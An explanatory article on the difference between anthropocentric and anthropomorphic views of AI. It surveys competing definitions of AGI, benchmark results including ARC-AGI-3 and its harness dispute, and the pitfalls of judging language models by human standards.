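# Anthropocentric and anthropomorphic views of artificial general intelligence, and whether AI is becoming human-like

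## What is the difference between anthropocentric and anthropomorphic views of AI?

An anthropocentric (human-centred) view of artificial intelligence (AI) considers how a system affects people, for example by helping a doctor choose a treatment or putting a clerk out of work. An anthropomorphic view (literally, one that gives something human form) considers how closely the system's thinking resembles that of people. Both terms begin with the Greek *anthropos*, "human being", and writers on AI often shift between the two views.

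Confusing the two views does the most harm in discussions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term usually means a machine with abilities about as broad as a person's, though *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) calls its meaning "elusive and contested". A machine that could do whatever a person can would matter enormously to people, but it would not necessarily think like a person. Whether AI systems become more like people as they grow more capable (convergence, for short) is an empirical question, and the evidence is hard to interpret when people confuse AI's purpose with its likeness to humans.

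### Two framings, four kinds of machine

In the anthropocentric view, people should design and assess AI by what it does for human concerns, however it thinks. In the anthropomorphic view, people should build AI, or call it intelligent, according to how closely its thinking resembles human thinking. A person can hold either view without the other, and a real or imaginary machine can meet both standards, only one, or neither.

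| | Human-like | Not human-like |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred | A companion robot that talks with lonely people | A protein-structure predictor used in medicine |
| Not human-centred | A brain emulation run for its own sake | A machine that turns all available matter into paperclips |

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, is the obvious real example for the top right. Drug researchers want the shapes, and it doesn't matter to them whether any biochemist has ever reasoned as the program does. The paperclip machine is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A faithful brain emulation, which would copy the workings of a particular brain in software, does not exist either. The bottom row has few real examples because someone pays for almost every real system and wants something from it.

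*What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2025) considers a pocket calculator used by a child who knows the symbols for numbers but has not yet learned to add. For that child, the calculator is a way to avoid learning, and Guest classes it as harmful displacement of a skill. An adult who already knows arithmetic loses nothing and saves time, so Guest rates the calculator as neutral or beneficial for the adult. The device is equally human-like in both cases because its circuits are the same, but its value to the child differs from its value to the adult.

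No single text is the standard source for this distinction. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman comes closest. The University of Maryland HCIL web page for his book *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* separates the goal of emulating human behaviour from the goal of making useful applications, and warns that designers go astray when they apply lessons from emulation to applications. Other writers put both goals under one heading. Yue and Shyu (2023), in *An overview of research on human-centered design*, list imitating human intelligence as one "human-centered" approach, alongside enhancing human capabilities and reflecting human values. Their paper is a weak preprint, but the confusion is not unique to it. Guest finds four themes conflated under "human-centred AI": support for human skills, human-aligned values, human behaviour as a benchmark, and the use of psychological methods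 to study machines. Only the first two are plainly about what AI does for people.

### Three uses of "anthropocentric"

The word "anthropocentric" has its own ambiguity, since authors use it for a purpose, for a yardstick and for a bias.

European law gives the clearest example of "anthropocentric" describing AI's purpose. Article 1 of the European Union's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024) commits the Union to promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The Italian text from the Council of the EU (2024) uses "antropocentrica" for "human-centric", and the amending regulation from the Council of the EU (2026) keeps the word. The term does not require AI to reason like a person.

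The term "anthropocentric" can describe how intelligence is measured. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) calls an anthropocentric frame of reference both legitimate and necessary. He grants that an intelligence very different from ours could exist and have value, but argues that any measurement of intelligence needs a defined scope, and that the tasks relevant to humans are the only scope researchers can at present approach and assess. He therefore rejects proposals to rank every possible agent on one absolute scale, such as Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's "universal intelligence". In the same passage, he also urges researchers to develop "a specifically human-like form of intelligence", but the argument about scope does not support this without another premise. It gives a reason to test machines on human tasks, but a machine might complete those tasks in a way no human would.

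Anthropocentric bias is a fault in reasoning, which *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) defines as judging language models by human standards without justification, and so refusing to recognise real competence that differs from our own. The paper contrasts it with anthropomorphic bias, the unjustified attribution of human qualities to a model. A footnote sets aside whether anyone should design models to have human-like capacities, the question that the anthropomorphic framing addresses. People can also adopt the anthropocentric framing without anthropocentric bias. For example, a doctor who cares only about patients has no reason to rate a protein predictor lower because its methods are strange.

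The computer scientist Pei Wang uses "anthropocentric" for what this section calls the anthropomorphic view. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, he objects that some definitions of AI are "too anthropocentric", meaning that they require a machine to have a human-like brain or to behave exactly as people do.

"Anthropomorphic" is also defined inconsistently. Axelsson and Shevlin (2026), in *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, cite a review of 57 robotics studies that found seven definitions of anthropomorphism, though the most common practice was to give none. They propose using "anthropomorphism" for human qualities that users perceive and "anthropomimesis" for human features that developers design in. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, adopt nearly the same distinction. People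 readily see a person in a machine that nobody designed to look like one. *AI Automatons* (2025) identifies language as a cause, because until recently only humans used it. A system that has learned from large amounts of human text can therefore seem human whether or not its developers wanted that. The user's impression and the designer's intention don't establish how the system works internally.

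The prediction that AI will become more human-like as it develops is separate from any view about what people ought to build. A commenter under the forum post *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* argues that a thinking machine belongs in a class with humans and almost nothing else, so anthropomorphic reasoning is for once justified. Chatham House's *Combining AI's Power with Self-centered Human Nature Could Be Dangerous* (2019) takes the opposite view and calls this prediction "anthropomorphic bias". Its main examples are AlphaGo and AlphaStar, game-playing programs whose unorthodox style surprised the best human players. These are fair examples of unhuman play, but they are weak evidence about systems that learn mostly from human writing, and they cannot show that the prediction is a bias rather than a hypothesis that could turn out true or false.

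### How a language model is made

Much of the recent evidence on that hypothesis comes from language models, and a few technical terms are unavoidable.

A neural network is a program made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another along connections of adjustable strength. Training adjusts those strengths a little at a time until the outputs improve. Despite their name, Wang does not count artificial neural networks among the systems that aim to copy the brain, because their designers used the brain as an inspiration and not as the standard of success.

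A neural network represents an input as a pattern of activity across its units. Two photographs of dogs usually produce more similar patterns than a photograph of a dog and one of a bridge. Researchers can record these patterns and compare them with those of another network or with recordings from a brain.

To make a language model, developers first train a network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer questions. Further training, called post-training, turns it into an assistant or a reasoning model. This often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and the model is adjusted to make similar answers more likely.

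A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. Millière and Rathkopf loosely compare it to giving a student pen and paper instead of demanding mental arithmetic. They explain that post-training for reasoning models typically combines curated examples of chains of thought with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can verify, such as mathematics problems. The text looks like human thought because it is written in readable sentences, but this doesn't show that it resembles human thought in substance.

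These stages complicate any claim that "the model" is human-like, because a base model and the assistant developers make from it may resemble people to different degrees.

### Human-like in what respect?

The left-hand column of the table above obscures a difference between two tests for whether an AI is human-like. Axelsson and Shevlin count a robot as human-like for its appearance, behaviour and interaction, such as having a head and a face or following social norms in conversation. According to the forum post *An anthropomorphic AI dilemma*, an AI that is very much like a human must share most of the underlying generators of human ability, most of which, the post presumes, nobody yet understands explicitly. Getting angry or being slow at arithmetic is neither necessary nor sufficient. The companion robot passes Axelsson and Shevlin's test but may well fail the forum post's, while a brain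 emulation running on servers would pass the forum post's test without having a face.

Both tests are reasonable, and they measure different things. Dietrich, Fields and colleagues, in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, make a related complaint about "human intelligence", which they find ill-defined and often conflated with wider human traits. "Human-like" has no definite meaning until somebody names the respect in which the comparison holds. Five such levels of comparison cover most of the research:

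- Abilities: which tasks the system can do, and how well.
- Behaviour: what it actually does, including the choices it makes and the mistakes it falls into. Two pupils with the same mark can miss different questions.
- Representations: how its internal activity encodes what it sees or reads. Comparisons with brain recordings mostly belong here.
- Internal steps: the procedure that leads from the problem to the answer.
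- Motives: what the system pursues, if it pursues anything.

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in his 1982 book *Vision* that a full account of any information-processing system needs three levels of analysis, which cover what the system computes and why, which representations and algorithm it uses, and what physical medium it runs in. Two systems can match at one level, and that match can hide a mismatch at another.

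A claim that a machine adds "as people do" needs to specify which people, and whether the likeness is in what they compute, the algorithm they use or their physical medium. To add 27 and 48, a schoolchild adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and then adds 1, 2 and 4 to get 7, which gives 75. An electronic calculator that works in binary adds 11011 to 110000, column by column, and gets 1001011, which is also 75. The child and the calculator compute the same thing, but one uses nerve cells and the other transistors. Their algorithms are partly alike, because both work through columns and carry, though in different bases. A younger child who starts at 48 and counts up 27 on her fingers also gets 75, but her procedure is less like the schoolchild's than the calculator's is.

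Of the five levels of comparison, abilities correspond to Marr's question of what a system computes, while representations and internal steps correspond to his question of how. Behaviour gives indirect evidence of how, because a characteristic mistake, such as forgetting to carry, often reveals the procedure that produced it. Motives fit Marr's scheme badly, because explaining how a machine adds does not explain why anyone, or anything, wants the sum.

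Wang states the same caution more formally. He describes any agent by the sequences of percepts it receives (P), internal states it passes through (S), and actions it takes (A). He then distinguishes five ways in which a computer (C) and a human (H) might be similar.

| Kind of likeness | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Structure | Percepts, states and actions: P(C) ≈ P(H), S(C) ≈ S(H), A(C) ≈ A(H) |
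| Behaviour | Percepts and actions only: P(C) ≈ P(H), A(C) ≈ A(H) |
| Capability | At some moments, a similar solution to a similar problem |
| Function | The rule f that turns a single problem into a solution: f(C) ≈ f(H) |
| Principle | The rule F that turns a whole history of percepts into a whole course of action: F(C) ≈ F(H) |

Likeness of capability requires very little. A chess program meets the condition whenever it finds the move a grandmaster would find, regardless of S, the record of what went on inside. Likeness of structure is far stricter, since nearly everything must match. Wang compares the difference to that between flying and flying like a bird: both are engineering goals, but anyone who assumes that flying means flying like a bird will reject many good aircraft.

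Wang concludes that progress towards one kind of likeness need not bring progress towards another. He argues that even an accurate simulation of the brain would not automatically produce human behaviour, though many people assume it would, because behaviour also depends on the human body and human experience. In his notation, copying the machinery behind S does nothing to make P(C) ≈ P(H), because an emulated brain that has never had a body receives different percepts from ours. It may act differently for that reason alone.

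## Do definitions of AGI require a human-like mind?

Hardly any definition of AGI requires a machine to think like a person. Most use a narrower human standard, such as conversation, jobs or the range of tasks people care about, and leave the machine's methods open. Two definitions can both require "human-level" ability but mean different kinds of likeness, as we would expect from Wang's distinctions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) mentions a survey from two decades ago that had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence.

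### Conversation and paid work

In Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, a judge exchanges text with an unseen person and an unseen machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell them apart. The machine can work in any way, but it has to seem human, which is an odd requirement for an intelligent machine. If it can multiply eight-digit numbers instantly, it has to pause, and perhaps make a mistake, or the judge will identify it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed decisively in 2025 and that the result got little news coverage.

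The same article credits the physicist Mark Gubrud with introducing the term AGI in 1997. Gubrud's paper was about nanotechnology and international security, and he used the term for systems that could replace human brains in work such as running a factory, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. He wrote that such systems might be modelled on the brain but did not have to be, so the term did not originally require a human-like mind.

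OpenAI's charter puts Gubrud's idea in economic terms, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The jobs and the standard of performance come from humans, but a machine could meet that standard using methods that no employee would recognise.

A good deal of money depends on this wording. According to Scientific American, under an agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, Microsoft keeps special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI says it has reached AGI, and an expert panel must verify the claim. The claim will be hard to verify. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that nobody can assess the charter's definition, because the set of tasks to check keeps growing. The set also changes as machines improve. Once a machine does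 a job cheaply, people stop earning much from it, so it no longer counts as the "economically valuable work" at which the machine must outperform them.

### A measure without people in it

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, the absolute scale that Chollet rejects, is an attempt from 2007 to define intelligence without reference to humans. Their informal version is that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version is a sum over every computable environment:

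Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that picks an action given everything the agent has observed so far.
- μ is an environment, which receives actions and sends back observations and rewards. A maze, a card game and a simulated stock market would all count.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it.
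- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ(π), the total, is the agent's intelligence.

Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one with K = 3 and a complicated one with K = 10. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/1024. An agent that earns the full reward in the simple environment and nothing in the other scores 0.125. An agent that earns half the reward in the simple environment and the full reward in the complicated one scores about 0.063. By this measure, the first agent is about twice as intelligent, and the calculation does not use human performance. People would not necessarily score well, since a short program can produce behaviour that looks like noise to us.

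Nobody can compute Υ exactly. The sum has infinitely many terms, but the bigger problem is K, the length of the shortest program that simulates an environment. Finding that program would require running every shorter candidate to check whether it also simulates the environment, and some candidates run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will stop.

No program can compute K, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, for every string. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a small program that finds and prints the first string whose K exceeds a million bits. That small program might be a few thousand bits long, which would contradict the definition of K, because no program shorter than a million bits can print that string. Researchers can still put an upper limit on K, because any program that prints the string provides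 one, and they can test an agent on a sample of environments.

Goldfeder and colleagues reject universal intelligence as infeasible for a different reason. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no single learning method works best for every problem. This objection is weaker than it looks because the theorem gives all problems equal weight, while Legg and Hutter give simple environments far more weight than complicated ones, so some agents can do better overall than others. A more serious difficulty is that K, and therefore the weights, depends on the programming language used to measure it, which a person has to choose.

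### Choosing the human range of tasks

The same theorem supports Chollet's reply to Legg and Hutter that a measure of intelligence needs a defined scope and that human tasks are the only scope within reach. If no method outperforms the others across all problems weighted equally, then "general" has to mean general over a specified set of problems.

Within the human scope, Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skill, rather than by the skill itself, after allowing for what the system knew at the start and how much practice it had. If two chess players reach the same rating, one after 200 games and the other after 20 million games with a library of openings, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. The range of tasks and the standard of efficiency both come from people, but the definition places no requirement on how the system learns.

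### The ten-domain score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the most detailed definitions, and the one that comes closest to requiring a human-like mind. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, it uses psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities in people.

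Psychometricians look for a few underlying abilities that would explain differences between people's test scores. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, trace the idea from Charles Spearman, who proposed a single general factor in 1904, through Louis Thurstone's seven "primary mental abilities" of 1938, to John Carroll, who arranged general and specific abilities in a hierarchy in 1993. Hendrycks and colleagues use a descendant of this work, Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which has general ability at the top, broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they took a version of the theory with sixteen broad abilities, dropped six physical or sensory ones, including smell and touch, and built ten domains for machines from the rest.

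Each domain is worth ten points, and a system that earns all 100 counts as AGI. There is no fixed exam, so graders test systems by hand on narrow tasks, such as rotating a shape mentally or recalling what somebody told the system yesterday. These are the published scores.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
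| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe this profile as "jagged". GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. A person with that combination would need urgent medical care. The scores date from October 2025, and OpenAI has released much stronger models since.

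Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that AI systems use strengths in one area to cover for weaknesses in another, which they call "capability contortions". A model that can't store memories may reread a huge transcript each time, and one that misremembers facts may look them up with a search tool. Their definition therefore requires the underlying abilities that people have, as well as the right results. It still doesn't prescribe human machinery, since they suggest that a small add-on module that keeps adjusting the network's connections could supply the missing memory. In the terms of the previous section, they require likeness in each ability but say little about internal steps.

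A list drawn from people may not suit machines. The factors come from differences among humans, who all have the same general kind of brain, and a machine's strengths needn't cluster in the same way. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) criticizes existing definitions as anthropocentric and warns that the word "memory" can mislead. We can say that a computer's memory is full or that it needs more installed, but neither makes sense for a person. Chen proposes defining intelligence as the ability to predict the future and benefit from the predictions. But he also wants a definition to stay close to ordinary usage, which people developed mostly by talking about one another.

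Adding up the domain scores has drawn criticism too. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain new information can be generally intelligent, however well it scores elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is a plain average and proposes a measure based on coherence across the domains. The choice of formula matters a lot, since a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero. Hendrycks and colleagues concede most of this. They say a system could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

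### Are people general?

All of this treats people as the model of generality. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, think that is a mistake, and that we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots. They argue that evolution fitted humans for survival in the physical world, and that we find things like walking easy because our ancestors needed them. Walking has proved hard for machines, while chess, which people find difficult, was much easier to automate. They say Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since programs that are not especially difficult to write beat him.

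Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine (an idealised computer), because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions.

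That last point is true but doesn't settle much. Nearly all possible functions are patternless tables of inputs and outputs that nobody would want to learn, and if generality is always relative to a scope, as Chollet holds, they don't count against us. The chess example is better, because people do care about chess. But people who could not beat Carlsen themselves built the programs that beat him, which looks like a fairly general ability.

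Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also do tasks that humans can't. This definition doesn't limit AI to human abilities, but it still uses human performance as a standard and requires somebody to decide what is important.

That decision is a value judgement. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that definitions of AGI are full of such judgements, rest on incompatible values, and present choices about what matters as technical questions. For example, the definition in OpenAI's charter covers paid work but not looking after one's own children. The ten-domain score gives speed the same weight as reasoning, and its sample tasks are in English. Legg and Hutter chose to give simple environments more weight. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want more democratic and participatory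 ways of imagining what machine intelligence should become.

Their argument is persuasive against anyone who claims to have found the one true definition, but it doesn't make all definitions equally useful. Someone who wants to forecast unemployment has good reason to prefer the economic one, as long as they say so. Aguilera Briones sensibly asks who wrote a given definition and what they stand to gain. A company that profits from a particular verdict may still have a sound definition, but other people should check it.

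### Learning unfamiliar games

Whether current systems have human-shaped abilities is partly an empirical question, and the best-known test follows Chollet's definition. Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes a series of puzzle benchmarks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third benchmark, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

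The test consists of small video games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and acts by pressing a handful of keys and sometimes by clicking. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The designers exclude letters, numbers and cultural symbols so that players rely only on basic notions, for example that objects persist, things fall and some things act with a purpose. Each game has several levels, and the later ones build on what the player worked out earlier.

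Scores depend on how many actions a system needs compared with people. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI takes a actions, the AI scores (h/a)² for that level. An AI that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 scores 1%, and one that takes 20 scores 25%. The credit for beating the baseline is capped, and later levels carry more weight.

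When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. The foundation dropped the games that didn't meet this standard, and an average person would fail some of those it kept. The baseline is also fairly demanding, because it comes from the better half of the players who completed each level.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7% and 99.9%. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still reported both figures at the end of October.

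The two Astra scores come from different harnesses, the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can carry over between turns. ARC Prize's Standard harness is a minimal setup for models from any company, and it lets a model keep the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed, preserving the model's reasoning between turns and condensing the record when it gets too long.

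OpenAI had been pressing for something like this since the summer. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI said it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at puzzle games when, by the company's account, the model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. The official score was 7.8%, and OpenAI reported 38.3% with the reasoning retained. OpenAI's title claims only a tripling, so the two figures may not come from the same set of games. Chollet accepted general settings that every customer can use but ruled out harnesses built specially for the test.

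Astra's detailed results suggest that memory was the main obstacle. With the Standard harness, increasing the model's reasoning effort from medium to maximum raised its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter, which let the model keep its earlier thoughts, it scored 98.4% at medium effort.

Astra's 99.9% score with the Provider Adapter is the better figure for comparing it with people, because a person playing the game also remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. The Standard harness is better for comparing models with each other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes press coverage, including TNW's own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, when Astra's like-for-like score was 62.7%. ARC Prize also says that Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. This presumably describes the Provider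 Adapter runs, because a score of 62.7% is too low to be consistent with it.

So by the benchmark's own standard, a machine can now learn these games about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize told the press that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", which is reasonable, because "any skill a human can" acquire covers much more than grid games. Developers may also be training for the format. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3, and that it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. That pattern is consistent with training on similar puzzles but doesn't prove it, and it isn't direct evidence about Astra.

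These results make Sol's abilities look less uneven. Part of the gap between its mathematics and puzzle scores came from the harness, and learning to play unfamiliar games is no longer an obvious weakness. Some of the unevenness also comes from using humans as the standard, which, as Scientific American points out, is why AI looks uneven and we don't. Humans would look uneven too if the standard included a bat's ability to echolocate.

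### One uneven system, four verdicts

People who agree about what a system can do may still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they define AGI differently. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues, for instance, hold that AGI already exists.

Suppose the assistant converses exactly as a person would within a single session. It gets full marks in nine of the ten domains but forgets everything when the session ends. It outperforms people at 55% of paid work, mostly jobs that can be finished in one session. In an unfamiliar game, it needs 20 actions where people need 10.

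| Definition | What it takes from people | Result | Is it AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Conversation | The judge can't tell it from a person | Yes, if passing is enough |
| OpenAI's charter | Paid work | Better than people at 55% of it | Yes, narrowly |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A list of mental abilities | 90% | No |
| ARC Prize | A range of tasks and a standard of efficiency | 25% | No |

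The "yes" under OpenAI's charter is consistent with a remark by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that AI need surpass only enough human abilities. The other two definitions give a "no" for different reasons. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, the system lacks a required ability, while under ARC Prize's it learns too slowly. A better memory might therefore satisfy the first definition but not the second.

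Aguilera Briones ran a similar exercise on a real dispute, over the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He judged the claim by several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. It held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under psychometric or learning-based definitions, and it could not be judged under economic ones without evidence that AI was replacing workers. He chose and scored the definitions himself, so the result is an illustration, and it predates Astra.

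If the imaginary assistant also has a searchable file of everything it has done, its result in the imitation game stays the same. The share of paid work it can do probably rises, since most jobs last longer than one sitting. On the ten-domain score, a grader who looks only at answers might award the missing ten points, while one who takes the warning about contortions seriously might withhold them. If the file includes notes on earlier moves, the assistant may also learn games in fewer actions, much as Astra did when it could keep its reasoning. The file doesn't change the assistant's trained network, so whether the assistant qualifies as AGI can depend on whether the file counts as part of the system.

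## When is it a mistake to judge an AI by human standards?

Judging an AI by human standards is a mistake when nobody has checked that a test measures the same thing in a machine as in a person. An English vocabulary test is a poor measure of intelligence in someone who speaks only Finnish. Tests made for people can also mislead researchers about language models, for less obvious reasons. Millière and Rathkopf distinguish two kinds of resulting error. Researchers may blame a failure on missing ability when something else caused it, or dismiss a success because the model's method differs from a human's.

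### Competence and performance

Both errors depend on the distinction between performance and competence, which Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence is its capacity to meet that standard under fair conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or fail despite having it because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf define competence in terms of computation to avoid assuming that a model "knows" things the way a person does.

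Psychologists who study people are wary of inferring too much from either a good result or a bad one. According to Millière and Rathkopf, researchers who study language models are wary only of good results and readily treat a failure as proof of incompetence. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that this asymmetry comes from a reasonable wish to avoid anthropomorphism. Some of the asymmetry is justified, since the test questions may have been in a model's training data. That is a reason to discount successes, but it doesn't make failures better evidence of incompetence.

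### Failures with another cause

Millière and Rathkopf use "auxiliary oversight" for the habit of overlooking causes of failure other than a lack of the ability being tested. The most familiar of the three causes they describe is a task demand, which is extra work the test requires beyond using that ability.

Grammar tests are a simple example. In a 2024 study that Millière and Rathkopf describe, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared two ways of testing whether a language model follows the rules of subject-verb agreement. The first was to ask the model which is the better English sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and have it answer 1 or 2. The second was to feed in each sentence without a question and measure the probability the model assigned to it. The model passed this second test if the grammatical sentence had the higher probability.

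The two methods gave different results, and the direct one's were often better. Answering the question requires a model to judge grammar as well as follow it. Many small children who would never say "every child have" couldn't answer the question either.

People and models may also take the same test under different conditions. "The dogs that the boy that the teachers like feeds are hungry" is grammatical but awkward. To get the verbs right, a reader has to match "teachers" with "like", "boy" with "feeds", and "dogs" with "are", despite the words in between. Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people outperformed language models on difficult nested sentences like this.

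Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people in the experiment had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. He put a few worked examples in the models' prompts to give them similar preparation. The models then did as well as the people or better, even on more deeply nested sentences than the people had faced. The examples may have taught the models the skill, just as the training and feedback may have taught the people. Lampinen's result removes the evidence for a human advantage, but it doesn't show that models and people process nested clauses in the same way.

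The third dispute is harder to settle. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that language models could match or beat the average person on several kinds of analogy puzzle. In one kind, ABC becomes ABE, and the solver must say what MNO becomes. The answer is MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tried the puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. Suppose the alphabet begins R, D, K, A, T, M. If RDK becomes RDT, then DKA becomes DKM, by the same rule as before. The models did worse on these, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list. A person who can see the list barely notices the counting, but the group said that language models of the time did it badly without a tool,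 such as a program they could run.

Millière and Rathkopf say that this difference could explain the drop, and the evidence they describe doesn't support a much stronger claim. They count a demand as auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability under study. Reporting on grammar is clearly separate from following it, but counting along a new alphabet is less clearly separate from seeing the analogy, because someone who can't find the letter two places on can't apply the rule. A model that can run code allows a cleaner test. If it solves the shuffled puzzles once a program does the counting, counting was the obstacle.

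These experiments used older models, so they are more useful for deciding how to test AI than for judging what it can do now. But the same problem still arises, as it did with the harness behind GPT-5.6 Sol's low official score on ARC-AGI-3.

The second cause of misleading failures is a computational bottleneck, a limit on how much computation a model can do before it answers. Theoretical results show that transformers, the usual design for language models, cannot solve many step-by-step problems if they have to answer immediately. A chain of thought eases this limit because the model does more computation with each piece of text it writes.

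Millière and Rathkopf separated the effect of computation from the effect of writing by running an experimental model that can repeat an internal calculation without producing text. The model had to fill in the missing word in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and then had to buy larger jars because something was too big. It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more, with no change in its training. A claim that a model can't do something should therefore state how much computation the model was allowed. Deciding how much would be fair in a comparison with a person is harder, because there is no way to convert a minute of human thought into a number of repetitions.

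The remaining cause is interference between mechanisms inside the network. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. A network could develop a general method and still do badly on new sums, because answers it had memorised earlier interfered until later training removed them. Other researchers found that a fully trained network can contain several methods that may interfere with each other.

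Millière and Rathkopf argue that a network with this problem still has the ability, even when the method's output is suppressed, because researchers can isolate the general method from whatever disrupts it. This is a fair reply to the objection that the network's ability is just fragile if the question is what the network has learned, but someone who relies on its sums will care more about how often they are correct.

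Researchers could excuse every failure if they were free to make up auxiliary factors. The best safeguard is to remove the supposed obstacle and see whether performance recovers, as Lampinen did. Millière and Rathkopf also recommend examining the network's internal mechanisms, but they warn that a plausible-looking circuit may contribute little to what the network does.

### Successes by an unfamiliar method

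The second anthropocentric error, "mechanistic chauvinism", is to assume that a model's method cannot be general if it differs from ours, even when the model does as well as people or better. In their preprint, Millière and Rathkopf say that a model with a general algorithm for addition is competent even if no school teaches that algorithm, but a model with a giant table of memorised sums isn't, because it has no answer for a sum outside the table.

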